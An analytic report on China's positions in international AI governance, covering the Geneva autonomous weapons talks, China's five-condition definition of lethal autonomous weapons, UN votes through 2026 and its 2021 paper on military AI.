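# Military risk and terrorist misuse in China's positions on international AI governance

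## Where AI rules are negotiated and what China asks for

China takes part in nearly all the international talks on artificial intelligence (AI). Its diplomats negotiate on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, have attended the summits on advanced AI that Britain started in 2023, and talk to the United States directly. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) surveyed these talks up to mid-2025 and found that companies and campaigners often take part, but governments set the agenda and settle the text. The resulting texts are mostly soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce.

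Critics often say that China steers these talks towards military use and terrorism, while Western governments ask for rules on the safety of the models themselves. The criticism is about framing, meaning which risk a text puts first and therefore which remedy it proposes. The Western approach, safety-centred governance, means testing, risk thresholds, incident reports and limits on release for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. One of its main aims is to prevent loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the command of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Misuse, which is deliberate harm by a person or group using an AI system, falls under both approaches. For example, a terrorist getting help with a pathogen from a chatbot is both a terrorism problem and a model-safety problem.

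Who has to change their behaviour depends on how the danger is framed. If the danger is an arms race, governments restrain each other. If it is a non-state group such as a terrorist organisation, governments cooperate against outsiders and can leave their own programmes unchanged. If it is the model itself, developers have to test it, report problems and sometimes withhold it. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese companies.

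The claim would gain support if Chinese delegations raised weapons or terrorists in forums with no military agenda, or if they opposed, or abstained on, texts that ask for model testing and incident reports. Statements about weapons at a weapons conference would not count as evidence. The claim would lose support if China asked for the same safeguards as Western governments at the same time, or signed safety-centred texts that some of those governments refused. It would also fail if China's main emphasis lay elsewhere, which there is some reason to suspect. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page lists seven documents from 2022 to 2025. Judging by their titles, one concerns military use and the rest concern ethics, general governance, and the spread of AI to developing countries. Titles are weak evidence, since a general text can still lead with weapons.

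### The forums

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the discussion since 2017. The group's reports are not legally binding, but a new protocol would bind the states that ratify it.

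All 193 UN members vote in the General Assembly, which handles disarmament in its First Committee. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each hold a veto. Its decisions can bind every UN member, but on AI it has mostly held debates. South Korea presided over an open debate in September 2025 that one speaker, according to the UN transcript, called the Council's first high-level debate on AI and peace and security.

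Two series of summits take place outside the UN. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Their hosts invite governments, companies and researchers, and each government chooses whether to endorse a non-binding closing text. The AI safety summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, also with non-binding results.

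Here too, the host decides whom to invite. Sheehan reports in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Chinese leaders believed their invitation to Bletchley came at the last minute, whereas the one to Paris came early and at leader level. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that it placed no new requirements on signatories, and that fear of exclusion from global rule-making was reason enough to sign. China's signature on such a text is therefore modest evidence of what worries Beijing.

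The United States and China hold bilateral talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two sides agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such talks produce political understandings that fall short of a treaty.

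China wants AI rules to be negotiated mainly through the UN. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), along with its usual call for equal emphasis on development and security. A month later, foreign minister Wang Yi asked for AI to stay under human control and for China and the United States to discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Human control, in its general sense, means that people decide on, supervise and can halt what an AI system or weapon does, but texts differ considerably in how much of it they require.

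Basu (2026) is more critical, arguing in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China has this preference because Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN and wants global norms that suit an authoritarian state. He expected China to use its new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to line up positions before UN votes. He wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the organization, but that claim is now out of date. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed its founding agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

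### Who speaks for China

The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control publishes China's positions on AI. The ministry says the department covers arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control, and global and regional security. Its director general, Sun Xiaobo, is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. In May 2026 he spoke at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in August at a UN meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an, and in October at the General Assembly's First Committee. A deputy director general, Li Chijiang, led the Chinese delegation to A Coruña, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

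Officials with this background can treat AI as one more issue of strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. Fu Cong, who then ran the department, did so in January 2022, when he told reporters that the five recognised nuclear powers should widen their joint talks to outer space, missile defence and "even AI and other emerging technologies" (The Japan Times, 2022).

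The nuclear treaty also includes a bargain in which states keep weapons from spreading and in return keep their right to peaceful use of the technology. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) moved from AI governance in general to principles for military AI, and then objected that non-proliferation should not deprive countries of the peaceful use of science and that excessive export controls should end. To a diplomat who thinks in these terms, American restrictions on AI chips look like a breach of the bargain.

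But the department does not bring up weapons everywhere. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, delivered in Xi'an, Sun (2026) set out China's position under four headings, in this order: development, safety and control, culture, and a global order centred on the UN. He warned that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and he asked all countries to guard against misuse. He did not mention military AI or terrorism. The speech suited an audience that had gathered to discuss human development, but as an arms control chief he could also have used it to raise military risk.

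Analysts disagree on how useful the department would be as a counterpart on frontier models. Sheehan thinks that having it lead the talks would improve on the 2024 Geneva round, which the ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs led. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from July 2026, is more doubtful. It says that an arms control framework may prove unworkable for the testing and release of commercial models because of the money at stake, and that the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI policy at home. The US has a similar arrangement. The State Department has an arms control bureau that covers emerging technology, while model testers are spread over several agencies, including the Energy Department, which has run classified evaluations of frontier models since April 2024.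 The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most testing expertise. China's nearest equivalent is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

The central agency at home is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which writes and enforces most of the country's binding rules on AI. For years its main concern was political content. Two organisations under the CAC produced the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide. Its second version, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the risk that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from an AI system. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that it mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The framework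 resembles Western safety policy more than any other Chinese text does, but it comes from a regulator with little experience of diplomacy. Anyone who reads only what Chinese diplomats say will therefore underestimate how much thought the state has given to frontier models. However, a domestic guide does not commit China to anything abroad.

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is going. One of its vice-ministers, the former AI researcher Wu Zhaohui, represented China at the Bletchley summit, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing represented it at the Paris summit. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, began coordinating AI policy among the ministries after ChatGPT appeared. The defence ministry represents the armed forces abroad, but the Central Military Commission commands them. Asia Society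 describes the military as a parallel channel that the foreign ministry cannot direct, so the diplomats who propose restraint in military AI do not control the forces that would have to exercise it.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and English translators have to choose one. In a 2018 speech to the Politburo, quoted in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), Xi Jinping said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, a phrase officials still repeat. Translated as "safe", it refers to machines that do not malfunction or escape their operators' control, whereas "secure" can refer to a country that controls its own technology and cannot be cut off from it by a rival. Sheehan concluded from the context that senior leaders had for years used the phrase to mean national security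 and sovereign control.

Sheehan leans toward the opposite reading of a later text. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called in the official English version for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a subsection on public safety, close to food, drugs and biosafety, while AI-generated content is covered elsewhere in the document. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, though he could not tell which ones.

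The English version of Sun's Xi'an speech uses "security risks" and "safety baseline" in the same sentence, where "security" and "safety" almost certainly translate the same Chinese word. How often "safety" appears in a translation is therefore a poor measure of what China stresses. The specific dangers a text names and the remedies it proposes are better guides. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more critical of the ambiguity. It ties the CAC's standards to the Party's political goals and describes key parts of the Chinese idea of AI safety as unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

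China's AI texts also repeat a set phrase, "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. This means security that is for all states and not one alliance, covers non-military dangers too, is pursued through dialogue, and is tied to development. The phrase goes with the Global Security Initiative, a general statement on world security with little operational detail, which Xi announced in April 2022. The initiative's leading principle is that no state should build its own security on the insecurity of others. The phrase appears in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and in arms control speeches on quite different subjects, such as *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), on biological and chemical weapons.

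Qiao-Franco and van Beek regard mentions of the Global Security Initiative in AI documents as signals of alignment with Xi, and argue that technical, economic and social concerns drive the policy. If they are right, the mentions are weak evidence of which AI risk China puts first. Diplomats can still invoke "common" security to criticize a country that seeks military superiority in AI or denies chips to a competitor.

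### China's main documents, 2018 to 2026

The list includes both foreign ministry papers and the technical guides from bodies under the CAC. The 2021 paper is not on the ministry's AI page, but another of the ministry's listings includes it and its date.

- April 2018: position paper for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts
- 14 December 2021: Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of AI
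- 17 November 2022: Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance of AI
- 20 October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative
- 4 July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance
- September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework, first version
- 27 September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All
- 21 April 2025: submission to the UN on AI in the military domain
- 26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan
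- 15 September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0
- 24 September 2025: AI+ International Cooperation Initiative
- November 2025: arms control white paper by the State Council Information Office (2025), with a chapter on emerging fields
- 17 July 2026: chair's statement of the World AI Conference in Shanghai
- 14 September 2026: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0
- October 2026: progress report on the capacity-building plan, the subject of People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026)

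### Three Western positions

The term "Western" covers at least three positions, which diverged after January 2025. The American position has changed most. Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 told federal agencies to reduce AI risks and to lead work on international frameworks. China was never the only country to raise military AI. Biden's government also led a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 55 states endorsed, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025).

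Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In Paris the next month, his vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development. A year later in New Delhi, Basu writes, the American delegation promoted the dominance of American chips and models. Washington has since partly returned to overseeing AI. Asia Society describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to thirty days with their most capable models before release, mainly to test for skill in cyberattacks. In September, Roytburg (2026) found in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

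Britain hosted the first safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus, because "security" in English usually implies an attacker, while "safety" includes faults and accidents. In Chinese, the old and new names would use the same word. The new name also shifts British vocabulary toward deliberate misuse, an emphasis that is part of what critics object to in Chinese texts.

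The European Union has gone furthest in writing safety-centred governance into law. Its AI Act, which Natorski describes as the first legally binding international regulation of AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act exempts systems built solely for military purposes. In the weapons talks, EU member states represent themselves and sometimes take different positions.

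## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The outcome of the Geneva talks depends on how states define an autonomous weapon. A broad definition covers weapons that armies already use, while a narrow one can limit a ban to weapons that nobody has. China supported a ban years before most Western governments would negotiate one, but it defined the weapons so narrowly that critics doubt the ban would have any effect.

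Most definitions of autonomous weapons cover only the moment of attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, describes them in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It considers them already a reality. The US Defense Department's directive, revised in 2023, uses nearly the same definition. Neither definition depends on whether the weapon learns or whether somebody could switch it off.

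### China's five conditions

China backed a legally binding protocol early, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). At the experts' session of April 2018, campaigners asked the Chinese delegation what it wanted to ban. According to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that want a treaty, the delegation said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Such a ban would have allowed an army to design, build and stockpile these weapons.

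Even so, China went further than the other permanent members of the Security Council. Britain, France, Russia and the United States, along with Israel, explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law at that session. About two dozen states, most of them European, saw no need for new law at that time.

For the same session China submitted a position paper with its own definition. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, quotes the five characteristics by which China defined a lethal autonomous weapon:

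- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive charge to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

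The conditions on termination and evolution describe loss of control in nearly the sense that Western governments gave it at Bletchley Park five years later. Concerns about weapons and runaway machines are therefore closer together in China's texts than the critics suggest. China still took its remedy from arms control, proposing to ban the use of such a machine in war without requiring developers to test their software.

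### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In December 2021, China's ambassador Li Song presented a broader paper on military AI to the Review Conference, the South China Morning Post reported. China returned to autonomous weapons in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The 2022 paper keeps the five conditions from 2018 almost word for word but uses them to define only "unacceptable" systems, which it proposes to prohibit. In 2018 the conditions had defined the whole subject of the talks, so a weapon that failed any one of them did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The 2022 paper leaves the general definition open and proposes to regulate a second category of "acceptable" systems, which brought weapons short of the extreme case into the discussion.

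For the unacceptable systems, China suggested a legal instrument modelled on the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or make them. If China meant to follow it closely, its ban would still have allowed development and production, as in 2018.

China says an acceptable system may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. This means that people can suspend it at any time and that it complies with the basic rules of war: distinction between fighters and civilians, proportionality between civilian harm and military gain, and precaution before an attack. China also asked for training for the people who develop and use these weapons, "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout the weapons' life cycle, and self-restraint in research. Enforcement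 would be weak because each country would decide on its own measures according to its national situation.

China argued for a narrow ban partly because the underlying technology has civilian uses, so a wider discussion would bring in more objections and make any result less likely. It also argued that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and even the right to peaceful use of the technology, a right that is also part of the nuclear non-proliferation bargain. Finally, it said that autonomy outside the chain of decisions that leads to a killing, for example in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern. This last point is correct, but it does not support the five conditions, because the ICRC's definition also excludes reconnaissance drones, which do not attack anything.

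China's paper also has no rule for a weapon that nobody can recall but that does not learn. Such a weapon escapes the ban, which applies only to systems with all five characteristics. It does not fit the acceptable category either, because people cannot suspend it at any time. It is a much more likely product than a self-improving weapon.

### A loitering munition under the five conditions

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an operator sends one over a stretch of front line for thirty minutes. Its software looks for vehicles shaped like tanks and steers the drone into one without human approval. The operator can call the drone back by radio until the final dive. The software does not change during the flight.

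The munition is lethal, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the autonomy condition is less clear. It chooses and attacks its target alone, which is enough for the ICRC and the Pentagon to count it as autonomous, but China's condition requires that there be no human intervention or control during the entire task. An operator who can call the munition back has some control. One could argue that unexercised control does not count, in which case the munition would meet this condition too.

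The munition does not meet the other three conditions. Somebody can terminate the operation through the recall link. The effect is not indiscriminate in China's sense, because the munition attacks only things that resemble tanks. It may mistake a tractor for a tank, but that is different from attacking regardless of the target. Its software is fixed, so it does not evolve. The munition therefore meets at most two of the five conditions, and the ban covers only weapons that meet all five.

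If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer supervise the munition or call it back, so it clearly meets the conditions on autonomy and termination. It still falls outside the ban because it continues to look for tanks and does not learn. This case is realistic, since armies want autonomy partly because radio links fail in battle. China's paper lists less dependence on humans and better survival on the battlefield among the purposes of autonomy.

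The weapon would fall under the ban only if engineers made it attack indiscriminately and also let it learn new abilities on its own. No commander would ask for the first change, and a weapon able to expand its own capabilities could probably tell targets apart. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would mostly cover conduct that is unlawful anyway.

Another problem with the evolution condition is that it depends on whether the weapon's abilities exceed "human expectations", and an inspector cannot determine those expectations by examining the weapon. China recognised part of this difficulty when it encouraged more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

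### What other governments want

The United States bases its position on existing law. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists an American paper on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology among the documents of 2018. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets the department decide what is appropriate. By September 2026 the American tone had softened. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the US delegate at a preparatory meeting praised the experts' work and asked for several more years of it. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law. Washington regards the loitering munition as an autonomous weapon that a commander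 may use if the particular attack is lawful.

Many European governments favour two tiers of rules. They would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully or under human control, and regulate the rest. France, which had refused to negotiate in 2018, endorsed this structure at the September meeting. It said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though it would accept less if others disagreed. China's 2022 paper also proposes two tiers but divides them differently. The Europeans would ban a weapon for a single serious defect, such as an inability to distinguish civilians from fighters, while China requires five defects at once. The second tier differs too, because the Europeans want common rules for it, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. Those rules would apply to the loitering munition. If its link failed, much would depend on how tightly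 the operator had limited its task before launch.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty soon and proposed that the Review Conference of November 2026 open negotiations on one. They differ from other supporters of two tiers mainly on legal force and timing. Switzerland, for instance, also wants a binding instrument but told the September meeting that it could accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Campaigners want stricter rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the prohibitions to cover autonomous weapons that target people, which would outlaw a loitering munition that targets soldiers but perhaps not one that targets tanks.

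Russia, at the other end of the debate, told the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that humans should control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

China's position on the weapons that armies are buying now is closer to those of Russia and the United States than its support for a ban suggests. All three would leave the choice of safeguards largely to national governments. Chinese officials do state the principle of human control firmly. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He replied that people must keep all relevant weapon systems under their control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). That principle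 is broad enough to cover the loitering munition with a jammed link, which China's proposed ban would not cover.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, in its First Committee and then in full session.

| Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
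|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In 2026 the resolution again had wide support, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

China abstained in the full Assembly in both 2023 and 2024. It had also abstained in the First Committee in 2023, where the United Nations press service lists it with Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The United States was in neither group. The 2023 resolution only stressed that the matter was urgent and requested a report from the Secretary-General on governments' views.

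These abstentions count against the claim that China steers AI diplomacy towards military risk. The Assembly was taking up that subject with nearly every government present, and a delegation that wanted to make weapons the centre of the world's AI debate could easily have advanced that aim by voting in favour.

China's statements from around the same time suggest two reasons for its votes, though that link is an inference. One is its preference for the CCW as the forum. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. China's *Working paper* (2025), addressed to the CCW's member states, calls the convention "the most appropriate forum" for the subject. China can block a text there but not in the General Assembly.

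In October 2025 China told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that it would support a legally binding instrument once conditions were mature, and that governments should first agree on the characteristics and scope of autonomous weapons. The statement, published on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, leaves open the possibility of a ban but sets no date and no test for when conditions would be mature.

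In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly partly addressed the objection about the forum by calling on the CCW's member states to finish the text that their experts were drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". It is unclear from the vote totals whether this was enough for China, and some governments may have disliked the phrase about negotiations as much as they had disliked the New York talks.

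### The text of September 2026 and the Review Conference

The expert group had worked since 2024 under a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration. Support for negotiations grew quickly. In November 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. According to WILPF, the women's league behind Reaching Critical Will, the count passed 70 during a session in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August the supporters included 66 parties to the CCW, about half of its 128 members.

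The formal process was slower. The member states' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate (Varella, 2025, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). In a written paper for that meeting, China supported the expert group and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible", but it did not repeat the five conditions or call for a ban. The paper gave more space to landmine clearance than to autonomous weapons. China cited its papers on military AI and on AI ethics as its contributions to the subject, but left out the 2022 working paper. China had spoken of a binding instrument only weeks earlier in New York, so these omissions do not amount to a withdrawal, but they suggest that the ban was no longer the part of its position it most wanted to advertise.

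On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States all accepted it. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A week later the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires human judgment and control, and includes measures on risk and accountability. Italy's delegate called the characterisation broad enough to refine in later negotiations.

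China's acceptance of a broad characterisation is a modest shift from 2018, when it wanted the five conditions to define the subject. A characterisation settles what the talks are about, but China can still argue that states should ban only the extreme cases within it.

Several governments regretted what the final text left out. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed subjects that still needed work, including standards for testing and limits on a weapon's ability to modify the parameters of its own mission. Limits on self-modification are close to China's evolution condition. They could have turned China's concern about self-changing weapons into a practical rule, well short of a ban on machines with all five characteristics. The final text does not include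 them, and the delegates did not say in their statements who objected.

At the preparatory meeting, governments also said what they wanted from the Review Conference. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, asked them to take the opportunity to begin negotiating a binding instrument, according to the UN transcript of the opening session. South Africa asked for a "clear negotiating mandate", and Austria warned that another mandate for discussion alone would settle nothing. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and India wanted it to continue deliberating. In one of the shortest statements, China welcomed the report, supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and said it expected the conference to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus. That wording allowed for either a negotiating mandate or one limited to discussion.

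The Review Conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November 2026. An overwhelming majority wanted a mandate that would lead to a treaty, and the seven sponsors hoped to finish one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The member states instead agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. They have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which is based on Associated Press reporting.

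This is still a small advance on the old mandate, because the task is now to produce an instrument rather than a set of elements for one. Nakamitsu called it a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

Most of the blame went to countries other than China. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Associated Press account does not mention China. This counts only slightly in China's favour, because Russia's objection alone was enough to stop a treaty mandate, so the conference did not test whether China would have accepted one.

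### The charge of strategic ambiguity

Since 2018, critics have accused China of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that it takes credit for supporting a ban while keeping every weapon it may want. Lawfare made the charge that spring and observed that China defined autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions". The bluntest critics say China wants to ban only weapons that nobody builds. An article in the Chinese Journal of International Politics, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, more mildly calls the definition "somewhat narrow" and notes that China continued to endorse a binding instrument.

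The loitering munition supports this. The definition is fairly clear, though: "autonomy" and "evolution" are vague terms, but a weapon must plainly meet all five conditions, and the effect of that requirement is plain too. China's commitments are more ambiguous. It has not said when conditions will be mature enough for a treaty, or whether its ban would ever extend to development and production. Its September 2026 statement did not even make clear whether it wanted negotiations to begin. A government can have honest reasons for leaving each of these questions open, including a wish to keep its bargaining position, but together these omissions mean that China has accepted no limit on a weapon in use today.

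One defence of China's proposal is that only a narrow ban can win consensus. China made this argument itself in 2022, and the failure of the more ambitious mandate in November 2026 gives it some support. The best precedent is the 1995 blinding laser protocol, which states agreed on by banning only one specific kind of laser. But that ban made China and others give up a weapon they could have sold or used, which China's proposal would not do. A Chinese manufacturer was marketing a blinding laser, the ZM-87, in the year of the ban. There is also little sign that the narrow version would pass, since Russia objects to any new prohibition and would presumably object to China's too.

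China's defenders can also point to the United States, which rejected new law outright in 2018 and which activists blamed, along with Russia, for the result in 2026. This is a fair response to the claim that China is the main obstacle to a treaty, since for most of the period China offered more than the United States did, at least on paper. It is a weaker response to the criticism of the definition, because American resistance does not widen the ban China proposed. That resistance may even have made it less risky for China to support a ban, since the other major powers were unlikely to accept one.

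The new mandate gives China two years to be more specific. China could start by addressing the gap in its 2022 paper and saying whether a state may use a weapon that chooses its own targets after its operator can no longer call it back.

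## China's 2021 paper on military AI and its 2025 restatement

China's broadest statement on military AI is the paper Li Song presented in Geneva in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. It covers much more than autonomous weapons, including research, data and technology barriers. Chinese officials still cite it as the basis of their position.

The paper and its later restatements are part of discussions about weapons or war, so their military focus proves little. They can still be used to test whether the rules China proposes would restrain its own forces as much as those of its rivals.

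### The eight headings

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) groups its requests to other states under eight headings. It has no clause on how states could verify each other's compliance. The third column below is therefore an estimate of what an outsider could find out, and the fourth is a judgment about who would have to change their plans.

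| Heading | What China asks of states | Could outsiders check? | Whom it mainly constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Prudence, especially from major countries, and no pursuit of "absolute military advantage" | No, it concerns intentions | The United States |
| Military policy | No use of military AI to start a war, pursue hegemony or undermine another country's sovereignty | Only after an attack, and the parties would dispute who was at fault | States that use force abroad |
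| Law and ethics | Respect for the laws of war, fewer civilian casualties, no malicious use of weapons | Partly, by investigating strikes | Any state at war |
| Technological security | Weapons under human control, efforts to ensure suspension "at any time", limits on military use of AI data | Suspension yes, with access to the weapon; data hardly at all | All makers of autonomous weapons, including China |
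| Research and development | Self-restraint, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, human responsibility, training | Only rules that states publish | All military developers, but loosely |
| Risk management | Tiered regulation, no premature use of dangerous technologies, steps against proliferation | Exports partly; the tiers only if states publish them | Each state under its own rules |
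| Rule-making | Talks open to all, leading to a universal regime | Yes, from attendance and votes | States that prefer to make rules among allies |
| International cooperation | Help for developing countries, no ideological lines or technology barriers | Yes, aid and trade rules are mostly public | The United States and its allies |

The requests on rule-making and cooperation would be the easiest for outsiders to check, but they have little to do with how an army fights. Foreign observers cannot see whether any country's military laboratories are exercising restraint.

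Under the heading on military policy, China opposes using an AI advantage against the sovereignty and territorial security of "other countries". This is less even-handed than it looks, because China regards Taiwan as part of China. On that view, a Chinese attack on the island with autonomous drones would be an internal matter, while American AI support for the island's defence would infringe Chinese sovereignty.

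The most concrete demands concern technological security. China says that relevant weapons "must be under human control", but it asks states only to make efforts to ensure that they can be suspended "at any time". The difference matters for a weapon such as a loitering munition, whose radio link an enemy may jam. A manufacturer could fit a recall link, accept that risk, and say that it had made the effort. A strict reading of "at any time" would rule out such a weapon. Suspension is also the easiest demand for an inspector to test directly, by asking the operators to halt the weapon during a trial, but a later software update could remove the function without any visible change.

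Tiered regulation means sorting uses of AI by danger and applying stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. A program that predicts when a truck needs repairs would presumably face fewer checks than one that picks targets. The paper does not specify the tiers or who would assign systems to them, so in practice each government would do its own sorting.

The demand on data is half a sentence long, and China does not explain whose data it means. The demand could mean that armies should not train targeting software on civilian records, or that companies should not give their data to the armed forces. Either rule would be awkward for China, whose policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces and civilian companies to share technology.

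### "Absolute military advantage"

A country has an absolute military advantage if its rivals cannot effectively resist or retaliate. China's objection to seeking such an advantage has a serious basis in nuclear strategy. If AI allowed one country to find nearly all of another's mobile missiles and submarines, the second country could no longer count on being able to retaliate. In a crisis, it might fire early for fear of losing its weapons. The country with the smaller arsenal has more to fear from this, and China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States.

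The rule also restricts the weaker side very little. A country that is behind can build military AI as fast as it likes and call it catching up, while the leader has to justify every further step. The 2021 paper makes this easier by accepting that countries will keep developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence.

The United States now comes close to declaring that it seeks the absolute advantage China wants states to renounce. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Donald Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". An American official could reply that a decisive advantage is not an absolute one, and China has never defined "absolute" precisely enough to settle the point.

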